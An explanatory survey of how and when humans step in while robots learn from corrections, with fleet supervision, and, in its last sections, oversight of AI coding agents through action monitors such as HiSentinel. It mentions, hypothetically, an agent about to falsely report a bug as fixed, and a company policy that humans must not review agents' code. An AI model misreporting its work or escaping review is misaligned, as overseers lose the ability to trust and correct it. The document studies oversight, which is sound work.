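On three simulated movement tasks, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger and performed as well as DAgger with 88% fewer supervisor actions. The supervisor in these tasks was a trained program, so the results don't include human delays. In an experiment with a physical robot handling fabric, LazyDAgger also reduced switches by 60% and raised the success rate. But in a simulated fabric task it needed more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger, so whether it saves effort depends on how long each switch takes.

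### Unfamiliar states and risky ones

In *ThriftyDAgger*, the same group (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changed the rule for calling the person. They point out that the robot's disagreement with the person is often a poor measure of risk, because a robot arm can take a different path through empty space without harm, while a tiny difference can ruin a grasp. Novelty is not enough either, because a robot can still fail at a delicate step after seeing many attempts at it.

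ThriftyDAgger therefore uses two measures. For novelty, it trains an ensemble of policies, each on a different random sample of the person's data, and calculates the variance of their proposed actions. For risk, another network estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, with a discount for slow success:

risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

The robot calls for help if either measure is above its threshold. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for the states it has visited.

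The supervisor chooses the share of time steps on which the robot may call for help, and the thresholds follow from that share. At 1%, each threshold is the score that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed. After 10,000 steps, that is roughly the 100th-highest novelty score and the 100th-highest risk score.

Because novelty and risk each have their own 1% target, the robot can call for help nearly twice as often as the supervisor asked. In the main test, it called because of novelty on 1.15% of steps and because of risk on 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%. The setting limits how often the robot calls, but not how long the person stays in control.

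In this test, one simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it onto a cylinder. The averages for interventions and human actions cover only successful training episodes. The last column shows how often the finished policy succeeded without help.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions per episode | Human actions per episode | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | – | – | – | 24 |
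| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Robot | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Robot | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

Using both measures clearly worked better than using either alone. ThriftyDAgger also beat human gating by 16 points, which Hoque and colleagues take as a sign that its requests for help were at least as informative as a person's choices of when to intervene. But the person took more than twice as many actions per episode under ThriftyDAgger, so the robot may have learned more just because it had more data.

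The comparison changes if watching counts as work. HG-DAgger also required the person to watch about 97 robot actions, for a total of about 117 steps of attention per episode. ThriftyDAgger required 44 steps plus the time lost in 0.88 interruptions. It therefore took less attention unless an interruption, including both switches, took up more than about 84 steps.

A physical surgical robot had to route a cable around pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with a policy trained using ThriftyDAgger and in 10 of 15 with one trained using HG-DAgger, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The person took a similar number of actions with both methods.

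### Three robots and a card game

The group also ran a user study in which each of 10 participants supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. In the three robot-gated arms, participants played Concentration, a card-matching memory game, until a robot requested help. In the human-gated arm, HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously. Each arm lasted 350 time steps. The table gives averages, with the paper's measure of spread after the ± sign.

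| Arm | Who starts an intervention | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 ± 2.5 | 198.0 ± 32.1 | 5.1 ± 1.9 | No card game | – |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 ± 4.8 | 234.1 ± 31.8 | 3.0 ± 2.4 | 17.7 ± 8.2 | 38.4 ± 14.1 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 ± 2.1 | 219.5 ± 43.3 | 5.1 ± 1.7 | 20.9 ± 7.9 | 37.1 ± 20.5 |
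| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 ± 2.1 | 179.4 ± 34.9 | 9.2 ± 2.0 | 33.0 ± 8.5 | 25.8 ± 19.3 |

The paper's headline gains of 58% in human performance (33.0 card pairs against 20.9) and 80% in robot performance (9.2 completed tasks against 5.1) compare ThriftyDAgger with the next best method. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. However, ThriftyDAgger still took up about half of the participants' time steps, far more than the term "robot-gated" might suggest.

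Ten participants are enough to detect a difference as large as the one in completed tasks. If the spreads are standard deviations and the results for each method are treated as coming from separate groups, the 95% range for ThriftyDAgger's lead is roughly 2 to 6 tasks over HG-DAgger and 4 to 20 card pairs over LazyDAgger. The gains are therefore probably real, but the exact percentages are unreliable. The study can't establish that ThriftyDAgger needed fewer human actions than HG-DAgger or left robots idle for less time than LazyDAgger, because chance could explain both differences.

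Surprisingly, participants who gave the robots their full attention got only 5.1 tasks done. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people struggled to follow three robots at once. That seems likely, but the study had no condition with one robot per person, so it can't separate overload from poor judgement about when to step in. It also measured only what people and robots achieved together, so it doesn't show how well the robots worked alone afterwards.

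### Learning when a person would step in

A robot can also learn from the person when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, ICML 2025) presents one such method, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM). A person first watches the robot and steps in whenever they choose. AIM then trains a network to score how likely the person would be to step in, given the state and the robot's action.

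In each state where the person has acted, the person's action gets a target score of −1. The robot's action gets +1 if it differs from the person's by more than a set amount. The robot calls for help when the score for its action exceeds a threshold. As it learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions get +1, so scores fall and it calls less often. Training also passes scores back to earlier states, so the robot can call before it makes a mistake.

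Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the person thought they needed to intervene, but the learner's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for requesting help. Later, the uncertainty rule triggered a request for help on a curve that the person thought the learner could handle. The example uses the variance threshold from EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method without ThriftyDAgger's separate risk estimate, so it doesn't show that ThriftyDAgger would have made the same two errors.

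The AIM paper compares AIM with ThriftyDAgger in the driving simulator and on a set of grid-world tasks, and reports a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency. AIM may have trouble with dangers unlike any in the first stage, because its +1 and −1 targets come only from states in which the person has acted.

### Robots that are stuck but safe

A robot can waste a person's time without doing anything dangerous. For example, it might repeatedly push a memory module against the edge of a slot until someone steps in. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn by trial and error while a person corrects them. They concluded that slow, unproductive exploration burdens people more than outright failure.

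Their program estimates progress as a value V between 0 and 1 and compares recent progress with an expected rate, ε per step:

risk = (1 − V) × sum of recent shortfalls below ε

Older shortfalls count for less. In an invented example without that discount, ε is 0.02 and V is now 0.3 for two robots. The first has made no progress for ten steps, so its risk is 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. The second robot's V fell by 0.05 in one step while it adjusted its grip, and it progressed as expected in the other nine, so its risk is 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.049. A threshold of 0.1 would flag only the first robot, which is stuck.

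When the risk gets too high, UniIntervene first tries to recover without a person. It searches its record of past interventions for a similar situation, picks a promising state that the robot reached later in that run, and uses a separate policy to move towards it. A person steps in if this fails.

Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. With HiL-SERL, an existing method that relies on people to notice problems, people intervened in 34.3% of the robot's training steps, and the trained robot succeeded in 81% of trials on average. Adding a program that predicts failures reduced interventions to 24.6% of steps, with 77% success. Adding UniIntervene reduced them to 14.6%, with 88% success. The fall in interventions is large, but each success rate rests on 100 trials, so the difference between 81% and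 88% may be due to chance.

The finding about unproductive exploration is an inference from these results, because the comparison doesn't break down operators' time by type of problem. Some support comes from two of the tasks, where a version without the progress-trend rule needed interventions on 16.9% of steps, compared with 11.1% for the full system. Someone still has to notice when the automatic recovery fails.

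### Showing the robot how to go back

People can also teach the robot how to recover. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) required operators who intervened to first move the robot back to a familiar state and then complete the current part of the task. The run had to end there, even if the task had more parts.

With HG-DAgger, when the robot went wrong, operators mostly continued the task from that point instead of moving the robot back to an earlier position. Going back is often easier to learn because many earlier positions will do, whereas continuing may require a precise movement, such as fitting a shirt collar onto a hanger, that works in only a few ways. Going back also lets the robot try again. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, attempts are independent, and failures do no lasting damage, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success.

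The second rule reserves human effort for the robot's own weak points. If an operator has intervened in the first part of a task, the second part begins from a state that the robot might not have reached alone, so corrections there may be of little use. In a simulated assembly task, stopping after the intervention gave better results for the same amount of data than letting the run continue.

On a real robot with two arms, RaC hung up shirts in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two used different robots and training methods, so the operators' rules explain only part of the difference. On RaC's robot, Hu and colleagues estimate that RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations. It also consistently outperformed their version of HG-DAgger.

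RaC is human-gated, but its budget doesn't count runs in which the robot succeeds without help. The operator still has to watch these runs in case something goes wrong, and such runs become more common as the robot improves. Five hours of data therefore probably took more than five hours of an operator's time.

### How far to trust a correction

A person who moves a robot backwards produces good training data, even though the move undoes progress. Other human actions may be slow, clumsy or different each time, so a robot that copies them exactly may learn the wrong behavior.

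Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, base trust on consistency. A large pretrained model proposes a movement, and a second model predicts how a person would correct it and how much those corrections would vary in each direction. The robot can then look for better movements within a limit based on

deviation = average over directions of (distance from predicted correction ÷ predicted spread)²

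Suppose people lower a plug by nearly the same amount each time, with a spread of 0.5 mm, but their sideways corrections have a spread of 3 mm. A movement 1.5 mm from the predicted correction contributes 9 to the average if the difference is in height and only 0.25 if it is sideways. The robot therefore follows people closely on height and can experiment more freely sideways.

Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for RLT, a method that stores human corrections without distinguishing how reliable they are. BEE's intervention rate was lower than RLT's on all three real tasks but slightly higher in simulation (27.4% against 26.2%). More human input doesn't always help. In phone charging, the original model succeeded in 90% of trials, but RLT reached only 58.3% after training with corrections and needed about three times as much data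 to reach 96.7%.

Consistency doesn't prove that people are right, though. If an operator always approaches a socket from an awkward angle, BEE will keep the robot close to that angle. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows more freedom. It learns a region of actions around those that people have taken. The robot can choose whichever action in that region it predicts will work best, with no penalty for differing from the person. If it chooses an action outside the region, training pushes it back towards a reference action learned from successful human examples. The robot therefore wouldn't learn to use a much better action that lay far outside the region.

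ReF-HIL also learns from when a person takes over. It lowers its estimates for the robot's actions in the last second before the takeover, up to ten in total. The program therefore learns from the robot's mistake as well as the person's solution, but it may penalize the wrong actions if the person was slow to notice the mistake. On five real tasks, robots reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished at 91.7% to 100%.

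### Watching or waiting for a call

The best argument for human gating is that people can notice things the robot can't. Kelly and colleagues point out that a driver has many sources of information the learner lacks. A person can also see a problem coming, as when the car ahead begins to turn. But human gating works only if the person is paying attention and can react in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule out HG-DAgger for tasks where people can't react in time.

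Robot gating doesn't require a person to watch constantly, but it is weakest when the robot is confidently wrong. The policies in an ensemble learn from much the same demonstrations, so they can all choose the same bad action. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate can catch familiar steps where the robot often fails, but Hoque and colleagues warn that it is reliable only near states it has learned from. The novelty measure is supposed to cover unfamiliar states, but it fails if the policies agree there.

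If a single robot could hurt someone, a person should be free to intervene at any time, and watching it is probably worth the effort. When the person has other work or several robots to look after, the robots usually need to decide when to ask for help. The user study supports this for three robots, although only on one simulated task.

Whoever starts an intervention doesn't have to be the one who decides when to hand back control. To hand back safely, a person has to guess what the robot will do next, whereas a program can compare the robot's proposed actions with the person's. A sensible arrangement would let either the person or the robot start an intervention and have the program indicate when their actions agree closely enough to end it. Kelly and colleagues objected to an earlier system in which both could start interventions, because the robot's requests could bring back frequent switching.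 LazyDAgger's stricter test for handing back would reduce that problem.

A robot-gated system also needs checks on runs in which the robot never asks for help. Someone could watch a random sample of these runs and count the moments when a person would have stepped in. Even if they found no missed problems in fifty runs, problems could still occur in about 6% of runs, which might be acceptable for folding towels but not for driving.

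## Dividing a few supervisors among many robots

Each participant in the card-game study looked after three robots and helped whichever one requested it. A company with a hundred robots and ten remote operators has to decide which robots to help first when twenty need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to make that decision while the robots are still learning.

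The robots in the fleet work separately but share one policy. At each time step, an allocation assigns people to robots, with at most one person per robot and one robot per person. If the robot can still work, the person steers it, and each steered action becomes a training example. If it has fallen over or got stuck for good, which the paper calls a constraint violation, the person performs a hard reset, such as standing it up again. A reset takes several time steps and produces no training data.

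A correction to one robot can help all of them because they share a policy, which the program keeps retraining on all the supervisors' corrections. Suppose a loose floor tile trips each of 100 robots once a day. A reset puts one robot back to work, while a correction that teaches the policy to step over the tile could prevent 100 falls a day. In the gain-per-minute formula, sharing a policy multiplies the visits by the number of robots without changing the minutes.

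### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation by its expected return on human effort:

return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, the reward is the number of tasks the fleet completes, and human time is the time people spend helping, measured in hundreds of steps. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when nobody helps. The next table compares two invented allocations for 20 robots and two people over 1,000 steps.

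| Allocation | Tasks completed | Human time (hundreds of steps) | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help whenever someone is free | 600 | 19 | 0.1 × 600 ÷ 20 = 3 |
| Help only the neediest robots | 480 | 7 | 0.1 × 480 ÷ 8 = 6 |

The second allocation has twice the return but completes 120 fewer tasks. The first spends 1,200 more steps of human time on those tasks, or ten steps each, so it is better if a task is worth more than ten steps of an operator's time. The ratio doesn't show which allocation is better, just as dividing benefit by effort could rank the requests for hints but not show when to stop.

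The first factor in the formula turns the totals into averages per robot and per person, so hiring two more people would double the second allocation's return to 12 even if they never helped a robot. The measure is therefore safest for comparing allocations with the same number of people.

### Which robot comes first

Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation rules that give every robot a priority score at every step. Each free supervisor goes to the highest-scoring robot without a helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if supervisors are free. Once a supervisor starts helping a robot, they stay for a minimum time to prevent constant switching, and longer if the robot still has high priority.

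The paper's own rule, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), prioritizes robots that need a reset, then robots whose uncertainty, measured by disagreement within an ensemble, exceeds a threshold, and then robots with a high estimated chance of violating a constraint. Risk here means the chance of a fall or similar failure, whereas in ThriftyDAgger it meant the chance of not reaching the goal.

The robots below are invented, but the thresholds, 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.5 for risk, are those the paper used for a walking humanoid.

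| Robot | Fallen | Uncertainty | Risk | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | – | – | 1 |
| B | No | 0.12 | 0.20 | 2 |
| C | No | 0.07 | 0.90 | 3 |
| D | No | 0.02 | 0.70 | 4 |
| E | No | 0.03 | 0.10 | No help |

Two supervisors would go to robots A and B, although C is much more likely to fall than B. The rule allows some falls in exchange for training data from the states the policy has learned least about.

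For the first 250 to 2,500 of the 10,000 training steps, depending on the task, C.U.R. assigns no one to fallen robots. A robot with a poor policy would soon fall again, so people spend their time steering a few other robots instead.

### A hundred robots and ten simulated supervisors

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: walking with a humanoid, walking with a four-legged robot called ANYmal, and manipulating a cube with a four-fingered hand. The supervisors were programs that had already learned the task. Each result averages three runs.

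One baseline learned only from demonstrations recorded in advance, with extra ones to match the human time C.U.R. used. Another gave robots random priorities, with a threshold set to use about as much human time as C.U.R. The other two adapted EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger to fleets, and both gave resets lower priority than their main score. C.U.R. had more successes than every baseline on all three tasks. At the largest gap, its return on human effort was 8.8 times as high as a baseline's.

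The results differ for the finished policies. The paper's appendix reports how many tasks these policies completed in another 10,000 steps, during which supervisors only reset robots.

| Allocation during training | Humanoid | ANYmal | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| EnsembleDAgger's uncertainty, then resets | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| ThriftyDAgger's score, then resets | – | – | 4,296 |
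| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Trained supervisor controls every robot | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random allocation produced a better policy for the hand than C.U.R. For the humanoid, C.U.R.'s lead of 25 tasks is within the variation between runs. C.U.R. clearly trained a better policy than random allocation only for ANYmal. Much of its advantage during training therefore probably came from getting fallen robots back to work, not from choosing better training examples. With the hand, it may have used much of its human time on resets after dropped cubes, from which the policy learned nothing.

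The random baseline was also at a disadvantage because it didn't prioritize fallen robots. A fairer baseline would reset those robots first and choose among the rest at random, which would show how much the uncertainty and risk scores add.

Another test varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. A single supervisor couldn't keep up with the resets. On the two walking tasks, 25 supervisors achieved nearly as much as 50, and 10 gave the highest return on human effort. The formula for that return multiplies by the number of supervisors, which favors larger groups. Ten supervisors scored higher than 25 and 50 despite this, but their lead over 1 and 5 may partly come from the formula.

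The physical test was much smaller. Two of the researchers supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes to target positions, with three trials of 250 steps for each rule. They steered the arms over the internet and reset the cubes by hand. C.U.R. again did best on every measure, but only narrowly. Hoque and colleagues think uncertainty was a poorer guide here because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The policy's uncertainty then becomes high in places where it needs no help, much as a reward model's does when it compares two equally good summaries.

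The simulated supervisors all acted alike, so they could not cause this problem. *IIFL* (2023), a follow-up, lets each supervisor do the task in their own way.

### Several calls at once

Return on human effort counts the time people spend helping but not the time they spend on call. It also gives the same score to two allocations that complete the same number of tasks, even if one leaves a robot stuck for an hour. Hoque and colleagues report idle time separately, but their supervisors moved between robots instantly and always knew what was going on. In the test of the finished policies, humanoids trained with C.U.R. were idle for five steps per reset, exactly as long as the reset took, so none had to wait for a supervisor.

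*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates one operator's workload from measurements of a single robot:

load = robots × (intervention time ÷ running time)

On a test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. Ten such robots would keep an operator busy 31% of the time. The estimates for three other tasks range from 8.5% to 23.6%. According to the paper, these averages don't set an upper limit on how long robots wait for help or how many need it at once.

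In a rough calculation that assumes the ten test-tube robots need help independently, about one call in four comes while the operator is helping another robot. If catching up before each call and recovering afterwards together take as long as the help itself, the operator's load rises to 62%, and more than two calls in five come while the operator is busy. Robots already in the queue would make the waits longer.

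In practice, robot failures are often correlated. Robots that share a policy share its weaknesses, so a change in lighting or a bad update could stop many of them at once. They can also share equipment. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with 96 robots in which a computer memory fault stopped four of them within two minutes. An arm holding a test tube can usually pause until someone is free, but a vehicle in traffic may not be able to, so a company may need more supervisors than the average load requires.

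Routine support can also overload people when nothing has gone wrong. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that need staff to load, receive and clean them. Normalised daily support time rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to 96–100 minutes with four. More deliveries were late with every fleet tested than with human porters alone, mainly because of this support work and the queues for it. In one comparison, the time staff spent idle in stretches of ten minutes or more, when they might recover between calls, also fell by 11.5 minutes a day per 100 beds.

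### Human effort in recent fleets

In Fleet-DAgger, a program decides which robots need help, but some later systems still let human operators decide when to intervene. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots learned eight tasks with one shared policy, and operators intervened when they thought a correction was necessary. *SOP* (2026) also feeds corrections from a fleet into a shared policy, and reports that the time needed to reach a given performance fell almost in proportion to the number of robots. This saves elapsed time but not necessarily human effort, which stays the same if twice as many robots need twice as many operators for half as long.

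Yu and colleagues provide evidence that human corrections can fail to keep up as a fleet grows. They trained policies with a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger and kept the collection time per robot fixed, so larger fleets supplied more data. As fleet size increased, performance improved at first, then levelled off on phone charging and phone packaging and fell on stool assembly. They suggest that people's limited capacity to monitor and intervene, along with changes in the data, may explain why performance stopped improving.

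The next stage used no new corrections. Operators marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, found similar moments in successful runs, and trained on those more often. Corrections had raised average success across five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, and this stage raised it to 97.3%, so most of the improvement came from the corrections.

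The second stage still took a lot of human work. The 96 robots finished 24 attempts a minute, and each attempt needed a label and a reset. If labeling and resetting together took half a minute per attempt, they would have kept 12 people busy, or one for every eight robots. On average, only 65 robots were running at a time. Faults accounted for only 1.3% of robot time, so during most of the other pauses the robots were presumably being reset or waiting for someone to be free. The whole fleet also stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

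Falling intervention rates also need careful interpretation. With *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects failures and lets people share control of several robots, the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, a method that learns from deployment records. But ARMADA started with a higher rate, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure, so its rate had more room to fall.

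In *Mulligan* (2026), a person generally controlled the robot for a smaller share of the time as it learned. But an operator still watched all 1,009 new attempts, so the attention per attempt hardly changed. The robot and operator together completed 98% of the attempts, and the robot alone might have completed fewer.

### Recording who did what

Suppose a robot's grasp starts to slip, and a person takes over for 20 seconds and finishes the lift. A project could count this as a prevented accident, 20 seconds of training data, and a completed task that shows how well the robot works. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, warn against such multiple counting. They recommend recording four human roles separately: taking control to prevent harm, supplying a correction to learn from, checking an outcome, and approving a change to the system.

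The record should also show who was in control at each moment, why control changed, and which later results can count as evidence about an earlier decision. Otherwise, because the lift succeeded, the robot may get credit for the grasp that slipped. TORL-VLA, a method that Luo and colleagues discuss, avoids this by not crediting the robot's actions before a takeover for success after it.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording both the action the robot proposed and the one it carried out. It counts a task as assisted if a person intervened at any point, even if the robot finished alone. It also distinguishes pulling a robot out of danger from showing it how to recover, because the robot learns different things from each. For example, a fast retreat may be the safest response to a slipping grasp but a poor demonstration of how to lift.

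Total human work can increase even when people take over from robots less often. Luo and colleagues point out that people may spend less time in control but more on demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals. They want reports to separate these kinds of work and to state what triggers an intervention, who may respond and how quickly they can act. A full count would also include resets, failed runs and the checks after each update. For a fleet, it should list the hours people spent on call and how long each robot waited, so a company can work out how many robots one person could look after.

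## When people should step in on long tasks done by AI agents

AI agents that write software for companies, like robots in a large fleet, do more than people can watch. An agent fixing a bug may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, editing code and running tests, and each step builds on earlier ones. At 20 seconds a step, reading a 300-step run takes 100 minutes, so most people look only at the finished code, if at all.

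*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the engineers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

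People still commented on more code in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, so the missing reviews may not have mattered much. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects and doesn't show how hard the code will be to maintain. They recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, but don't say how to choose them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who want humans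 to stay accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

### Checking an action before it happens

Even a careful review of finished code may come too late to save the work. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Runs typically became impossible to rescue at around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure appeared only at around step 16, so someone who waits for an error message will often step in too late.

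Zhao and colleagues built HiSentinel, a small language model that reads each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. HiSentinel can allow the action, redirect the agent by blocking the action and explaining what to fix, or order a hard pause until a person supplies missing information, permission or a preference. Only the pause takes up human time, so HiSentinel works like a robot-gated request, except that it can also let the agent try again without a person's help.

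In one task, an agent had to stop a documentation program from giving false warnings about missing pages. It proposed an edit that added a new condition but left the warning in place. HiSentinel blocked the edit and prompted the agent for a narrower correction. The agent reread the code, moved the check before the warning, and passed all the tests. Without HiSentinel, it failed the task.

### Turning finished runs into labels

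The sentinel has to decide before anyone knows what an action will lead to. A finished run records both the action and its consequences, so Zhao and colleagues used such runs to create training examples. They collected 6,923 decision points and had GPT-5.5 label them as allow, redirect or hard pause, using what happened next as evidence. The question was whether stepping in would help the agent finish the task:

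benefit of stepping in = chance of success with help − chance of success if the agent carries on

Suppose an agent runs a test with a command that hides whether the test passed. This is bad practice, but if the agent is about to read the full output, its chance of success might be 70% with or without help, so the right label is "allow". If the agent has edited the wrong file and is about to report the bug as fixed, a redirect might raise its chance of success from 10% to 60%. These percentages are invented, and GPT-5.5 gave only a label for each case.

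Human reviewers then checked the 2,252 points where the first round of labels called for stepping in, and rejected 570 of them (25.3%). Most of the rejected cases were imperfect actions the agent could recover from, problems it was already fixing, or pauses before it needed the information. Leaving these steps alone saves human attention and avoids derailing a run that is going well.

Necessary pauses are rare in ordinary runs. To get more examples, the researchers used real conversations in which an agent had asked a developer a question and needed the answer to make progress. They removed the question and the answer, so the sentinel had to recognise from the earlier steps that the agent needed a person.

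Training used a larger model as a teacher. The teacher saw what happened after each action, while the sentinel saw only what came before. In simplified form, training minimised

loss = error on the label + λ × gate × gap between teacher and sentinel

The gap compares the sentinel's and the teacher's probabilities that someone should step in. If the sentinel gives redirect a probability of 0.5 and pause 0.2, its total is 0.7, and a teacher at 0.9 pulls it upwards. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts. The gate is 1 if the teacher is right and seeing the outcome raised its probability for the right answer. Otherwise the gate is 0, so the sentinel copies the teacher only where hindsight helped. This part leaves out pauses taken from conversations, because what happened next already depended on the human's answer.

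Hindsight makes the labels better informed, but they are still judgements. Each run shows only one continuation, so nobody knows whether a failed agent would have succeeded if a person had stepped in at a given point.

### Fewer than half of the interventions helped

The table shows the percentage of tasks that two fairly small agents, Qwen3-Coder and Devstral, solved with different kinds of help. The 50 bug-fixing tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The 100 tasks from Ask or Assume leave out essential details, so the agent does best if it asks for them. HiSentinel here is the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

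| Help during the run | Qwen3-Coder, bug fixing | Qwen3-Coder, missing details | Devstral, bug fixing | Devstral, missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 23 | 20 | 19 |
| Agent criticises its own work | 34 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Untrained model checks every action | 32 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Feedback every five steps, from a list of common errors | 20 | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| Feedback every five steps, from a trained critic | 28 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
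| HiSentinel | 44 | 33 | 30 | 27 |

On the bug-fixing tasks with Qwen3-Coder, HiSentinel rescued eight runs and spoiled one, while feedback from the list of common errors rescued one and spoiled six. Zhao and colleagues also rated each intervention by what was known at the time, and found 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. They found only 3 of the 284 scheduled interventions beneficial. The advice and the timing both differed, so this comparison can't show how much the timing contributed to the results.

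HiSentinel stepped in almost five times per task. If a person had supplied all of that help, more than half of the interruptions would have been wasted.

Removing hindsight from the training led to fewer false alarms but more missed mistakes, and the number of tasks solved fell from 22 to 17 or 18. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent can often ignore a harmless false alarm, while a missed mistake goes ahead. This is a reason to make redirects sensitive. Pauses should probably have a stricter threshold, because an unnecessary pause interrupts a person.

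With only 50 tasks, though, differences of this size are unreliable. In another test, reusing earlier calculations to save computing time changed only 13 of 896 matched decisions, but the number of solved tasks again fell from 22 to 18. HiSentinel helped in every combination of agent and task collection tested, so the overall benefit is more credible than its exact size. The benefit was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, whose success rate rose from 60% to 66% on bug fixing and from 58% to 61% on tasks with missing details. The models also processed over 50% more text per task.

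When work paused for a question in these tests, a program with the full task description replied in place of a person, giving only the information needed to answer. The other methods could also ask the program questions but rarely did, so some of HiSentinel's lead on tasks with missing details may come simply from asking. A real developer might take an hour to reply, misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

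The sentinel was much better at recognising when a person was needed than at recognising mistakes. On the labelled test data, its F1 score was 92.9% for pauses and 66.3% for redirects. In a separate set of failed runs, it identified the exact step of the decisive error 9.8% of the time. Ye and colleagues had a larger model take over at random steps, and choosing the right step remains difficult.

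### Reviewing the plan or changing it halfway

An agent can follow a bad plan through a long series of sensible actions, so checking each action separately might not reveal the problem. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1,338 runs in which agents had ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a test. The agents changed their training method, data source or sequence of stages between consecutive training attempts in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). Otherwise they made smaller changes, such as adjusting the learning rate.

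The initial plan depended more on the agent than on the task. Anthropic's Claude Code usually started by training all the model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex CLI usually started by training a small add-on to the model.

In one experiment, a person reviewed an agent's plan for training a model on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, before training began. The agent proposed supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The reviewer told it to keep this stage short and spend most of the time on reinforcement learning. The agent agreed, then skipped fine-tuning altogether after finding that the model didn't need it. But it stuck to the new plan as firmly as agents stick to their own. Its best score came early, most later attempts scored zero, and it never went back to the best version of the model.

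In the other experiment, Lim and colleagues restarted three finished runs, each from a point partway through. They told the agent once to switch to a named alternative, which in each case included reinforcement learning, and gave it only the time left in the original run. They also restarted the runs and told the agent to reconsider its strategy, without naming an alternative. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises.

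| What happened after the restart point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had carried on alone | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Agent was told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Agent was told to switch to a named strategy | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The agents told to reconsider all decided to continue with supervised fine-tuning. Naming an alternative made the difference, although two problems out of 30 is very little evidence of improvement on AIME.

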